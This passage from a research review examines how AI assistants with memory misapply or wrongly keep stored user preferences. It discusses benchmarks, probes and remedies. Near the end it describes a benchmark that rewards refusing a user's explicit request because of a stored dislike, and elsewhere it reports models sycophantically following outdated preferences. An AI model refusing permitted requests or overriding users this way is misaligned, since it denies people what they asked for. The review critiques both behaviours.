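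Some of the scenarios also require speculative inferences. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. Experts reviewed every scenario, and a move is plausible, but the user could also be on vacation in Arizona. An advisor that silently revised its notes on evidence like this would sometimes replace a true fact with a false one.

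### Why knowing about a change isn't enough

Some models recognized that a memory was outdated but still based their plans on it. In the scenarios about a single fact, Qwen3.5-27B answered 76% of the direct questions correctly but only 39% of the ordinary requests. Both scores come from the same scenarios, so in at least 37% of them the model could identify the change but didn't act on it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the minimum is 21%.

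A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work, identifies the fact in doubt, so the model only has to look for evidence. A request for a commuting plan doesn't raise the issue, so the model has to recall the leg injury unprompted, connect it with cycling and change the plan.

Chao and colleagues measured attention in the two Qwen3.5 models, using up to 20 cases per group, and found only a weak link from the new conversation back to the old one. This suggests that the models didn't reconcile the two conversations until the request arrived. At that point, correct answers tended to come with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old, but the attention may not have caused the better answers.

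Even when LightMem retrieved the new information for an ordinary request, the answer failed 78.6% of the time. Chao and colleagues conclude that the system handled the update as just another piece of material, without determining which version was current.

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) give another reason why checking a draft may not catch the error. A check can examine only what the draft contains, and an open-ended answer usually doesn't state the outdated assumption behind it. For example, a plan that allows twenty minutes for the trip to work may assume that the user still cycles, but not mention a bike.

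This explanation doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did about equally well on direct questions and ordinary requests, and some memory systems did better on ordinary requests. For those models, the main problem was detecting the change.

Assistants can also fail to act on a preference they remember when that preference hasn't changed. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests the same preference twice, once by asking about it and once with a request where it matters. In its opening example, an assistant stores a peanut allergy that came up while it was polishing an email, then ignores the allergy when it recommends a Thai dish. Even the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered, and they did worst on preferences about health and therapy.

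Mem0, a memory system, raised the share of remembered preferences that GPT-4o mini acted on in that test from 16.3% to 54.6%, so memory doesn't make assistants worse at everything. But in *When Does Memory Help?*, agents failed to act on the latest value in 25 of the 55 episodes where the system had retrieved it.

### When the user has stated a newer preference

MemSyco-Bench comes closest to testing whether an old memory can override what a user has since said. In one of its five tasks, a simulated user's preference changes during a long conversation, and a later request depends on the current preference without indicating which one to use. Xiang and colleagues recorded how often the answer followed the outdated preference.

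DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 16% of the time when it could read the whole conversation. When it had to rely on one of seven memory systems, the rate rose to between 22% and 49%. Mem0 and LightMem had the highest rates. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the rate was 56% with the whole conversation and between 51% and 70% with the memory systems.

For DeepSeek, then, much of the damage came from replacing the conversation with notes. Qwen3-8B's results point to problems both in retrieval and in how the model used what was retrieved. The memory system LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases, which left the model little chance of answering correctly. A-Mem, another memory system, retrieved both the old and new preferences 99% of the time, but the model chose correctly in only 24% of those cases. With Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference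 and 26% when it received both.

Xiang and colleagues call this sycophancy, because the model goes along with a view the user used to hold. Under the definitions used here, it is a preference hallucination whenever the user stated the new preference. These rates are therefore better evidence than STALE's that stored context can override a user's statement. But they don't show what happens when the user repeats the new preference in the request, as someone in Ruth's position might after one bad recommendation.

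### Real preferences in the wrong place

OP-Bench tests for over-personalization, which includes irrelevant personal details, repetitive answers and excessive agreement with the user. It has 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on long conversations from an existing dataset. The six models tested scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it.

More elaborate memory systems did worse than plain retrieval. These are GPT-4o mini's results, with higher scores meaning less over-personalization:

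| Memory | Overall score | Questions unrelated to the user's interests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 | 77.6 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 |

MemU and MemOS summarize a user's memories, build a profile of the person or link events, which could make the notes more prominent and harder to leave out. The researchers found that, after adjusting for length, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The same systems recalled facts about the user better than plain retrieval did, so some over-personalization may come with better memory. The exception is Mem0, which had by far the worst recall and still over-personalized more than plain retrieval did.

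The headline drop in scores makes memory look worse than it is. A model with no information about the user can't bring up their hobbies in answer to a question about web protocols, so it automatically scores near-perfectly on unrelated questions. Over half of the benchmark measures repetition, and some similarity between answers is expected when an assistant takes the same person's tastes into account.

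Part of the OP-Bench score comes from questions in which the user refers to a past event that never happened and the assistant should refuse to confirm it, which is the opposite of memory overriding the user. GPT-4o mini scored 68.5 on these questions without memory and between 22.2 and 26.8 with it. OP-Bench is therefore good evidence that assistants use memories where they don't belong, but it doesn't measure how often those memories contradict what a user has said.

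*Beyond Similarity* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents. They failed sycophancy tests 19.3% of the time on average without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with it. Personal memories also affected the settings the agents chose when using software tools. A wrong setting is more serious than an unwanted remark about coffee, because the user may not see it before the agent acts on it.

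### Whether to ignore, mention or follow a preference

How much a real preference should affect an answer depends on the request. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) introduced RPEval, which sorts preferences into three classes for each request. The assistant should *ignore* a preference that has no bearing on the request. A preference should *support* the answer when the user would want both tailored and general suggestions, and *dominate* it when the user would want only tailored ones.

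When Ruth asks what to do with her own savings, the advisor should base its recommendation mainly on her wish for income. If she asks how different kinds of funds work, it might use income funds as one example among several. It should ignore her wish for income when she asks about a savings account for her nephew.

In one version of the test, the model sees a request and a single preference, and chooses the right class. Feng and colleagues explicitly told the models to consider whether the preference applied. These are the shares they classified correctly:

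| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models had the most trouble with preferences they should have ignored. When the researchers supplied three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them 75% of the time. No model did so more than 12% of the time, and GPT-5 never did. The models also overused preferences in their written answers. They rarely left out a preference that mattered, but more often restricted an answer to the user's tastes or added tailored suggestions that nobody needed.

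Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results with several preferences fit that claim, but the table doesn't, because the smallest model has the lowest score for "ignore". With only four models, mostly from different developers, it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the effect of capability.

RPEval measures how models misapply users' real preferences, but some of its cases come close to overriding what the user said. In one example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that suggests fast tracks is right about the user's taste but works against the wish expressed in the request. The more a user says about what they want this time, the closer misapplying an old preference comes to contradicting a new one.

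Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the circumstances differ so that the preference should guide the answer in only one. The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and gave appropriate answers to both in only 4% to 18%.

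These figures are probably too harsh. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs where a model offered one option based on the preference and another without it, although this can be a sensible answer when the circumstances are unclear. Their main example is also debatable. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market, with just enough credit on a wristband for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but such a user might well agree with the advice.

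In all of these tests, researchers or annotators decided when a preference applied. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asks users to judge responses that use their stored memories in different ways, which is a better way to settle cases like the coffee example.

### Telling the model to be selective

BenchPreS avoids most of these borderline cases. It has models write formal messages on a user's behalf, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax official. Each of its 10 invented users has about 152 stored attributes, five of which are writing preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each of 39 tasks and kept only the cases on which they all agreed.

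The models often applied users' real preferences about how the assistant should write to letters meant for someone else, where they obviously didn't belong. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another compared a tenant's short rental history to a salad bar at a donut convention. Poor recall didn't cause these failures, since all ten models could list every stored preference. The messages also didn't contradict anything the users had said.

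Yoon and colleagues then added two sentences to the prompt. These told the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms. The table shows how often four models applied unsuitable and suitable preferences before and after the change:

| Model | Unsuitable, standard prompt | Unsuitable, selective prompt | Suitable, standard prompt | Suitable, selective prompt |
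|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The two-sentence instruction was remarkably effective, although, as Yoon and colleagues stress, it didn't eliminate the problem. Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four models to the best and lost less than four percentage points on suitable preferences. It could evidently already identify jokes as unsuitable for a loan officer. The standard prompt's statement that the memories should influence the response probably accounts for some of its original score.

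The instruction also changed the effect of step-by-step reasoning. With the standard prompt, models that reasoned before answering applied more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. In the failure example that Yoon and colleagues print, the model went through the stored preferences like a checklist, including a sarcastic tone and a newsletter format. With the selective prompt, the reasoning version of a large Qwen3 model applied fewer unsuitable preferences and more suitable ones than the version without reasoning.

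An operator may not get the same improvement by adding a line to an advisor's system prompt. Yoon and colleagues put the instruction right next to the task, but a system prompt may be thousands of tokens away from the user's request. Formal letters also have familiar rules, so the word "appropriate" is enough to indicate what a model should leave out.

PairPref's situations have no such rules, and a stricter prompt helped less there. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose among four prepared replies, the prompt reduced its misuse of the preference from 11.5% to 3.6%. But when models wrote their own answers, they continued to use the preference in both situations. Investment advice is more like PairPref. Ruth's advisor would have no etiquette rule for deciding that a 2023 note about growth no longer applies, so it would have to work that out from what she said.

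## Why does the context win over the user's words?

The simplest explanation is that a language model continues its whole context with likely text, and the user's sentence is only one part of that context. Ruth's wish for income has less influence on the output because more of the context suggests a different preference.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of context with two probability distributions. The first, *p*(*y* | *x*), gives the probability of each reply *y* to a request *x*. The second, *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*), gives the probability of each reply when the context also contains information *u* about the user. A memory or profile affects advice by making these distributions differ, and the difference can lie in the probabilities of single words. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks for a gift for a cat. Irrelevant stored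 preferences raise the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively", and the suggestions shift toward a party.

This explanation is correct, but it would fit any result. If the advisor had recommended an income fund, that would have been the likely continuation too. It also doesn't explain why models that identify the right preference when asked still act on the wrong one. In STALE, for instance, Qwen3.5-27B often recognized that a user's circumstances had changed but, given the same history, made plans as if they hadn't.

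Poor retrieval explains only some of these cases. *Know It, Act on It* examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o mini, using the memory system Mem0, could recall a preference but didn't act on it. In 30.7% of them, the model acted correctly once the researchers supplied the right conversation. In another 53.0%, it did so only when given the preference itself as a plain statement. In the remaining 16.2%, it didn't act on the preference even then.

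### Knowing, deciding and writing

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) divides the handling of a stored preference into three steps to find where a model goes wrong. The model must have information about whether the preference applies, decide whether to use or suppress it, and write a reply that follows that decision. A failure at any step could produce a reply that wrongly uses the preference.

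The study took its test cases from BenchPreS and RPEval, which measure how models misapply users' real preferences. It tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In one condition, the model only labeled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". In another, it only wrote the reply. GPT-5.4 then gave each reply a leakage score from 1 to 10 for how much it reflected preferences that didn't belong in it.

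Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99% of the inapplicable preferences in BenchPreS, but its replies still had an average leakage score of 9.44. For example, it identified a joke as inappropriate for a loan application but still included one.

To observe the decision, Jang and colleagues added a condition in which the model labels the preferences and then writes the reply in the same response. They also tried making the decision in a separate call and giving the model its own labels when it wrote. These are the results for BenchPreS:

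| Model | Correct "Suppress" labels, labeling only | Correct "Suppress" labels, labeling then writing | Leakage, writing only | Leakage, labeling then writing | Leakage, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

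Models labeled preferences less accurately when they also had to write the reply. Ministral-3-8B changed the most, from suppressing most of the inapplicable preferences to applying nearly all of them. Replies usually followed the labels. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, replies followed a wrong label more often than they ignored a correct one. Jang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in deciding which preferences to apply, which breaks down once the model also has to answer.

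That explanation fits Ministral-3-8B well, but Gemma less well. When Gemma labeled the preferences before writing, it still got 90% of the inapplicable ones right, and its leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83. So a tendency to decide wrongly can't easily account for the original 9.44. Perhaps Gemma makes no decision when it is asked only to write, much as the models in PrefEval could follow a preference but rarely did so without a reminder. A reply written directly contains no label, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model decided wrongly or didn't decide at all.

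The prompts could also explain some of the gap. The labeling prompt includes a warning that a preference may conflict with the norms of the situation, but the writing prompt has only an instruction to consider what is relevant and appropriate. Yoon and colleagues had already found that two sentences in the prompt about suppressing unsuitable preferences could greatly improve the same kind of letter.

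More reasoning by itself didn't help. On BenchPreS, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 8.04 for leakage with a low reasoning budget and 8.06 with a high one. With its thinking mode on, Gemma scored 9.57 when it wrote directly, but 5.08 when the prompt told it to label the preferences while thinking. This also suggests that it matters whether something makes the model consider the preferences.

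### What the probes can establish

The model might have lost track of which preferences apply once it had to write a reply. Jang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers like those Neplenbroek and colleagues used to predict a user's gender from a model's internal state. The probe takes the model's state at the last token of each preference and predicts whether that preference applies.

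Probes trained on the labeling prompts and tested on the writing prompts had an AUROC between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen inapplicable one, so guessing would give 0.5. No preference appeared in both the training and test data, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. Information about which preferences applied was therefore present when the model was about to write, in much the same form as when it only had to label them.

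Jang and colleagues found that models could misapply preferences even when a probe predicted with high confidence that those preferences should be suppressed. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can detect in it.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) show in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* that detecting a signal inside a model does not prove that the signal affects its answers. They gave models false claims, some worded with authority and some as rumors. In a test with facts about countries and states, a direction in the model's internal state distinguished the two wordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The wording changed how often the model accepted the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points. But when the researchers altered the model's state along that direction, one layer at a time, the largest effect was 0.038, compared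 with 0.492 on the same scale for the wording itself.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper presents this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1% also depends on how much evidence the model needs before it calls something a hazard. A model could rank every case perfectly and still miss half the hazards if that threshold were too high.

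### Lost sensitivity or a shifted bias

The threshold is also central to Jang and colleagues' main finding. They draw on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence.

Suppose a doctor starts diagnosing tumors in more healthy patients. She may have lost sensitivity, because her eyesight has worsened and she can no longer tell a tumor from a harmless shadow. Or her bias may have shifted, so that she sees as well as before but now calls anything slightly suspicious a tumor. In that case she will also catch more of the real tumors, which helps distinguish a shift in bias from a loss of sensitivity.

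For a language model, researchers can measure the tendency directly. Just before the model writes a label, they read the probabilities it assigns to the two options and compute a decision score:

*s* = log *p*(Apply) − log *p*(Suppress)

The score is positive when "Apply" is more likely than "Suppress" and negative when it is less likely. On BenchPreS, adding the instruction to write a reply raised Ministral-3-8B's score by an average of 3.028. Since the score is a difference of natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 21.

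Take some invented starting values to see what such a shift does. Suppose that applicable preferences average +3 and inapplicable ones −2 when the model only has to label them:

| Situation | Applicable preferences | Inapplicable preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling only | +3 | −2 | 5 |
| Shifted bias | +6.028 | +1.028 | 5 |
| Lost sensitivity | +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the averages are as far apart as before, but both are above zero, so the model would apply a typical inapplicable preference. The model's probability of "Apply" for such a preference would rise from about 12% to 74%. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 3.028 would restore every original decision. In the last row, the two kinds of preference are hard to tell apart, and no cutoff would help much.

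For the measurement, Jang and colleagues used prompts that differed only in what came after the labeling step. They asked for nothing more in one version, a reply to the user in another, and the words "Task completed." in a control. They read the scores before the model wrote anything further, so a reply in progress couldn't have influenced the label. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences so that one mistake wouldn't cause the next.

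The instruction to write a reply moved the scores toward "Apply" in all 12 combinations, by 1.259 to 5.165 on BenchPreS and by 0.300 to 1.449 on RPEval. The control had little effect on three of the models and moved Gemma toward "Suppress", so the extra step wasn't the cause. The models' ability to rank applicable preferences above inapplicable ones barely changed. In 11 of the 12 combinations, any loss was within the margin the researchers set for noise, and in the twelfth it was just outside.

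This is good evidence that the bias shifted, but weaker evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. The ranking got slightly worse in nine of the 12 combinations, and for Ministral-3-8B the noise margins were wide enough to hide a modest loss. The 3.028 is also an average over both kinds of preference, which may have moved by different amounts.

It is less clear which part of the instruction caused the shift. When the researchers gave Ministral-3-14B a shorter writing instruction without the words "Apply" and "Suppress", its shift on BenchPreS fell from 2.441 to 1.618, so the wording matters, but most of the shift remained. The main instruction also asks for a reply that reflects what is appropriate "for this user", and this request to personalize may move the scores more than a plain request to write would.

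### Two attempts to undo the shift

If the shift causes the leakage, removing the shift should reduce it. Jang and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to estimate the size of the shift for each model and dataset. They then subtracted that estimate from the decision score before the model chose each label, and let the model write its reply as usual.

On BenchPreS, the correction raised Ministral-3-8B's share of correct "Suppress" labels from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%. It had little effect on replies for the preferences RPEval states explicitly. Leakage fell from 5.37 to 4.94 for Ministral-3-8B, from 5.05 to 4.72 for Ministral-3-14B and from 5.37 to 5.03 for Qwen, and stayed at 4.68 for Gemma. The correction also made some models miss a few more preferences that they should have applied, though their replies satisfied those preferences about as well as before.

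The test shows that the score affects the label and that the label affects the reply. It doesn't show where the shift came from, because subtracting a constant would make any model suppress more, regardless of why its cutoff was too low. The method also needs a label to correct, and an ordinary advisor doesn't write one.

Making the decision in a separate call avoids the shift altogether. On BenchPreS, this gave the lowest leakage for every model, as the table above shows. On RPEval, the results were mixed:

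- With explicit preferences, Gemma's leakage was 5.23, worse than the 4.68 it scored when it labeled and wrote together. Its shift there was only 0.300, the smallest of all, so neither method had much to correct.
- With preferences that the model had to infer from earlier conversations, both Ministral models leaked more with separate calls (5.98 and 6.22) than when they labeled and wrote together (5.53 and 5.21).

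The result for the smaller Ministral doesn't fit the theory well. The model labeled 68% of the inapplicable inferred preferences correctly when labeling was its only task, and 50% when it also had to write. Better labels should have led to less leakage. Some of the problem probably arose in the writing, or in how the model used labels supplied to it.

Even when the models only labeled preferences and didn't have to write a reply, they got 19% to 34% of RPEval's inapplicable preferences wrong. The shift from labeling to replying therefore explains much of the failure on formal letters, where the right decision is obvious, but less of the failure on everyday requests, where the right decision is less clear. Advice about savings is more like the everyday requests.

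### When a user's history changes the facts

Information about a user can also distort answers that have nothing to do with preferences. Sun, Zhan and colleagues define a personalization-induced hallucination as a factual error that a model makes only when it has the user's information. The most likely answer is correct under *p*(*y* | *x*) but wrong under *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*).

Researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half are about the user and require the conversation history, and the other half are general factual questions that can't be answered from the history. The researchers tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with four ways of supplying the history. The models answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly, and they did worse when given more of the history.

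These figures greatly overstate how often a user's history would corrupt an ordinary answer, because the researchers deliberately chose factual questions that resembled each user's past conversations. Their prompts inflated the figures further. The retrieval prompt, for instance, told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", even when the question was about general knowledge. A model that obeyed and replied that the history didn't contain the answer would presumably have been marked wrong.

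Sun, Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the model favored the correct answer, with and without the history, to find where the history interferes. When the history led to a factual error, it made the correct answer less likely in the middle and later layers, but when the question was about the user, the history made the correct answer more likely in the later layers. The effects were strongest at layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 43 of 48 in Qwen2.5 14B. So the history seems to have its main effect late in the computation, after the model has processed the basic meaning of the text.

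The researchers attribute the errors to "entanglement", meaning the model represents facts and user information along overlapping directions, so that changing one disturbs the other. The evidence for this is weaker. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful uses of the history from helpful ones, and it worked well in the later layers. But all the harmful examples were general questions and all the helpful ones were about the user, so the probe may simply have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

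The same doubt applies to their remedy. When the probe detects a high risk, the system subtracts the change that the history made to the model's internal state at the chosen layer, which largely amounts to answering without the history. At lower risk, it only nudges the state in either direction. This combination raised factual accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.2% and lowered performance on questions about the user by at most 3.6 percentage points. But it would work with or without entanglement, because a model should ignore a history that doesn't contain the answer.

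### Does training reward visible personalization?

One possible reason the instruction to write favors "Apply" is that models learn the habit from human ratings. Developers often collect people's judgments of replies, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters like replies that include details about the user, the chatbot would learn to include them whenever it can.

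Ratings also reflect things that nobody asked the raters to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities participants were asked about, such as factuality. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models rely too heavily on simple cues, including length and compliance, when they score unfamiliar replies. Using a stored preference could look like compliance, but neither study tested that.

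Some researchers deliberately reward personalization. *PrLM* (2025) trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies, always treating the reply based on the user's profile as the better one. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) used the same rule for 10,000 training examples. A chatbot trained against such a reward model would not be rewarded for leaving a preference out. But in both cases the researchers chose the rule themselves rather than deriving it from people's ratings, and there is no evidence that the developers of widely used assistants do the same.

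The best evidence on what people want comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and it goes against the simple version of the explanation. Its 87 participants compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT requests, one written with their stored memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use the memories where appropriate, participants preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When it was encouraged to use them as much as possible, they preferred the reply with memories 34.6% of the time and the one without 49.3%.

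Automatic graders chose replies that used memories more often than participants did. Among the pairs where participants had a clear preference, participants chose the reply with memories 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for an LLM judge and 81.1% for a reward model that could see the memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found that removing the memories from the reward model's input reversed its preference. The study selected pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the percentages don't describe typical replies, but they do compare participants and graders on the same pairs.

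Automatic graders that stand in for human raters therefore seem more likely than the raters themselves to encourage excessive personalization. This is still an inference, because nobody has trained an assistant with and without such a grader and measured whether its decision scores change.

The habit could also predate any training on ratings. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied models that invent facts about fictitious names. The models' internal states distinguished fake names from real ones perfectly, but a mechanism that copies the prominent name into the answer overrode that signal. The paper found this gap between detection and behavior in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that such models could recognize an association with a cultural identity but not act on it. If stored preferences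 work like prominent names, a model may repeat them partly because they are in its context.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which examines models that judge an action to be wrong and then take it, instead attributes this behavior to later training. These studies concern invented names, cultural associations and moral choices, so they can't settle where a bias about preferences comes from. Jang and colleagues tested only models that had already been through the later training.

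### From a misapplied preference to a replaced one

The shift toward "Apply" can explain why an advisor uses a real preference where it doesn't belong. It explains preference hallucination, which is a different error, less well than one might expect.

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the model judges each preference against the situation, while Ruth's advisor has two preferences that compete. Suppose it gives her stated wish for income a score of +3 and the old note about growth a score of −2. If the instruction to write adds 3.028 to each, both scores become positive and the advisor applies both preferences. It might recommend a fund that pays some income and also aims for growth. That is bad advice for Ruth, but her own wish still has the higher score. For growth to replace income, something would have to lower the score of what she said or raise the note's score much more than hers.

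The shift is also in the wrong direction to explain the most common failure in PrefEval, where models didn't apply the user's preference at all, or the cases in *Know It, Act on It* where the model ignored a preference stated in its prompt.

Context might also override the user's words because it carries more authority. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 7B accepted a false claim about an object's color 90% of the time when the prompt stated it with authority, and 14% of the time when the prompt presented it as a rumor. Swapping the related internal values between matched prompts reproduced 68% of that effect, so here those values did influence the answer. Citing evidence or a credible source also made the model more likely to accept the claim. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

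An advisor could be open to the same influence if it receives its memory notes under a heading that labels them factual, and a user might not be able to counter it just by insisting. This is uncertain because Shih and colleagues tested claims in the context against facts the model had learned in training, whereas a user's stated preference and a stored note are both in the context.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found the closest case so far of a user's own statement losing influence inside a model, but it concerned users' gender rather than their preferences. Nobody has yet measured decision scores for a stated preference and a stored one that contradicts it, so it is unknown whether the bias that Jang and colleagues found plays any part when an advisor replaces the stated preference with the stored one.

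## What reduces the problem?

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to have the model work out what each stored preference should affect before it answers. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this through prompting alone. On requests that depended on a preference the user had since changed, Qwen3-8B followed the current preference 31% of the time without MemAdapter and 91% with it. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, improved from 86% to 94%.

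Researchers tested most of the other remedies on related failures, such as missing a change in the user's circumstances or bringing up a hobby where it doesn't belong. PrefEval's reminders and fine-tuning helped models follow stated preferences, but mostly by stopping the models from overlooking them. Some remedies could also make an advisor worse, because a system that relies less on stored preferences may ignore ones it should use.

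### Asking about contradictions during the conversation

The earliest chance to prevent an error is when the user sends a message that doesn't fit what they said before. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, sort each new message into one of three classes. A normal message is compatible with the user's earlier requirements. An explicit revision openly changes or replaces one of them. An implicit conflict is incompatible with an earlier requirement, with no sign that the user has changed it.

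Suppose Ruth has told the advisor that she wants income. If she adds that she wants low fees, the message is normal and the advisor should respect both wishes. If she writes "Actually, let's go for growth", she has revised her goal and the advisor should follow the new one. But if she asks for a fund that reinvests everything it earns, without mentioning income, her request implicitly conflicts with her goal, and the advisor should ask whether she has changed her mind. The investor in the financial study who wanted non-cyclical stocks and then showed an interest in consumer discretionary companies created the same kind of conflict.

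Models rarely raise such conflicts on their own. Wang and colleagues gave 16 models 60 conversations that ended in an implicit conflict and let them reply freely. The models recognized the conflict 20% of the time on average, and the best model 32%. Asking the models to sort the messages into the three classes raised the average only to 25% and lowered GPT-5.5's score from 30% to 12%. Models often labeled the conflicts as normal messages.

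Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check each message before the advisor replies. They generated most of the training data automatically. Their system took a real conversation, listed the user's requirements, invented a new requirement that was incompatible with one of them, and wrote a natural message that implied it. A filter then removed messages that didn't really conflict. A detector trained without this filter found only 24% of the implicit conflicts in the full benchmark, while one trained with it found 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 43%, and Qwen3.5-4B found 13% before training.

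The drawback is that the advisor asks unnecessary questions. Judging from the published averages, the detector correctly labeled about 79% of messages without an implicit conflict, roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.8. But implicit conflicts made up 42% of the benchmark and are presumably much rarer in ordinary conversation. If 5 messages in 100 contained one, the detector would catch about four of them and mislabel about 20 of the other 95. If half of those mistakes were false alarms, the advisor would ask ten needless questions for every four useful ones. An operator could reduce the needless questions by having the advisor ask only when the answer would change its recommendation.

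Wang and colleagues tested only whether the detector noticed conflicts, not whether asking the user about them leads to better advice. Better advice also depends on how well the advisor phrases the question and whether the user understands it.

### Searching memory for conflicts with a request

Sometimes a request conflicts with something in the user's file. In *PACE*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) built a test in which an assistant has about 2,000 stored facts about a user and people close to them, and must decide whether to carry out a request. For example, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend who, according to the file, has a shellfish allergy. About half of the 3,249 requests conflict with the facts, and the rest are fine.

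An ordinary search for "seafood restaurant" may not find facts about an allergy. Kim and colleagues propose PACEMAKER, which first has a model list up to three ways the request could go wrong, such as a schedule clash or a dietary restriction. It searches for facts about each, then looks through facts similar to the ones it found. Finally, a model selects up to ten facts that bear on the decision.

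The table shows how often two models reached the right decision for the right reason:

| Facts given to the model | GPT-5.4 mini, conflicting requests | GPT-5.4 mini, other requests | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, conflicting requests | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by keyword search | 40.3% | 91.3% | 57.2% | 77.9% |
| All stored facts | 55.7% | 90.9% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
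| Found by PACEMAKER | 59.2% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Only the relevant facts | 76.5% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 89.9% |

PACEMAKER clearly beat keyword search on conflicting requests without doing worse on the others. But it did only about four percentage points better than giving the model the whole file, and it added four model calls and about 7.5 seconds to each request. With PACEMAKER, Gemini reached the wrong decision on 14% of the requests it should have carried out, slightly less often than with keyword search.

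PACE creates a more serious risk by treating some dislikes as reasons to refuse. In one of its examples, a user asks for a table at a very loud nightclub, ideally near the speakers. The user's file lists a dislike of loud nightlife, so the benchmark's correct answer is to reject the request. That answer lets stored context override what the user has just explicitly asked for, and a developer who tuned an advisor to score well on such cases would be training it to do the same.

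The search itself could still be useful to an advisor. A shellfish allergy or a conflicting appointment is worth mentioning whatever the user has asked for. For a matter of taste, the advisor could briefly mention the old preference and book the table anyway.

### Checking old notes when new information arrives

A memory system can also resolve a conflict when it stores the new information, so the advisor never receives two contradictory notes. Chao and colleagues built their prototype, CUPMem, to do this.

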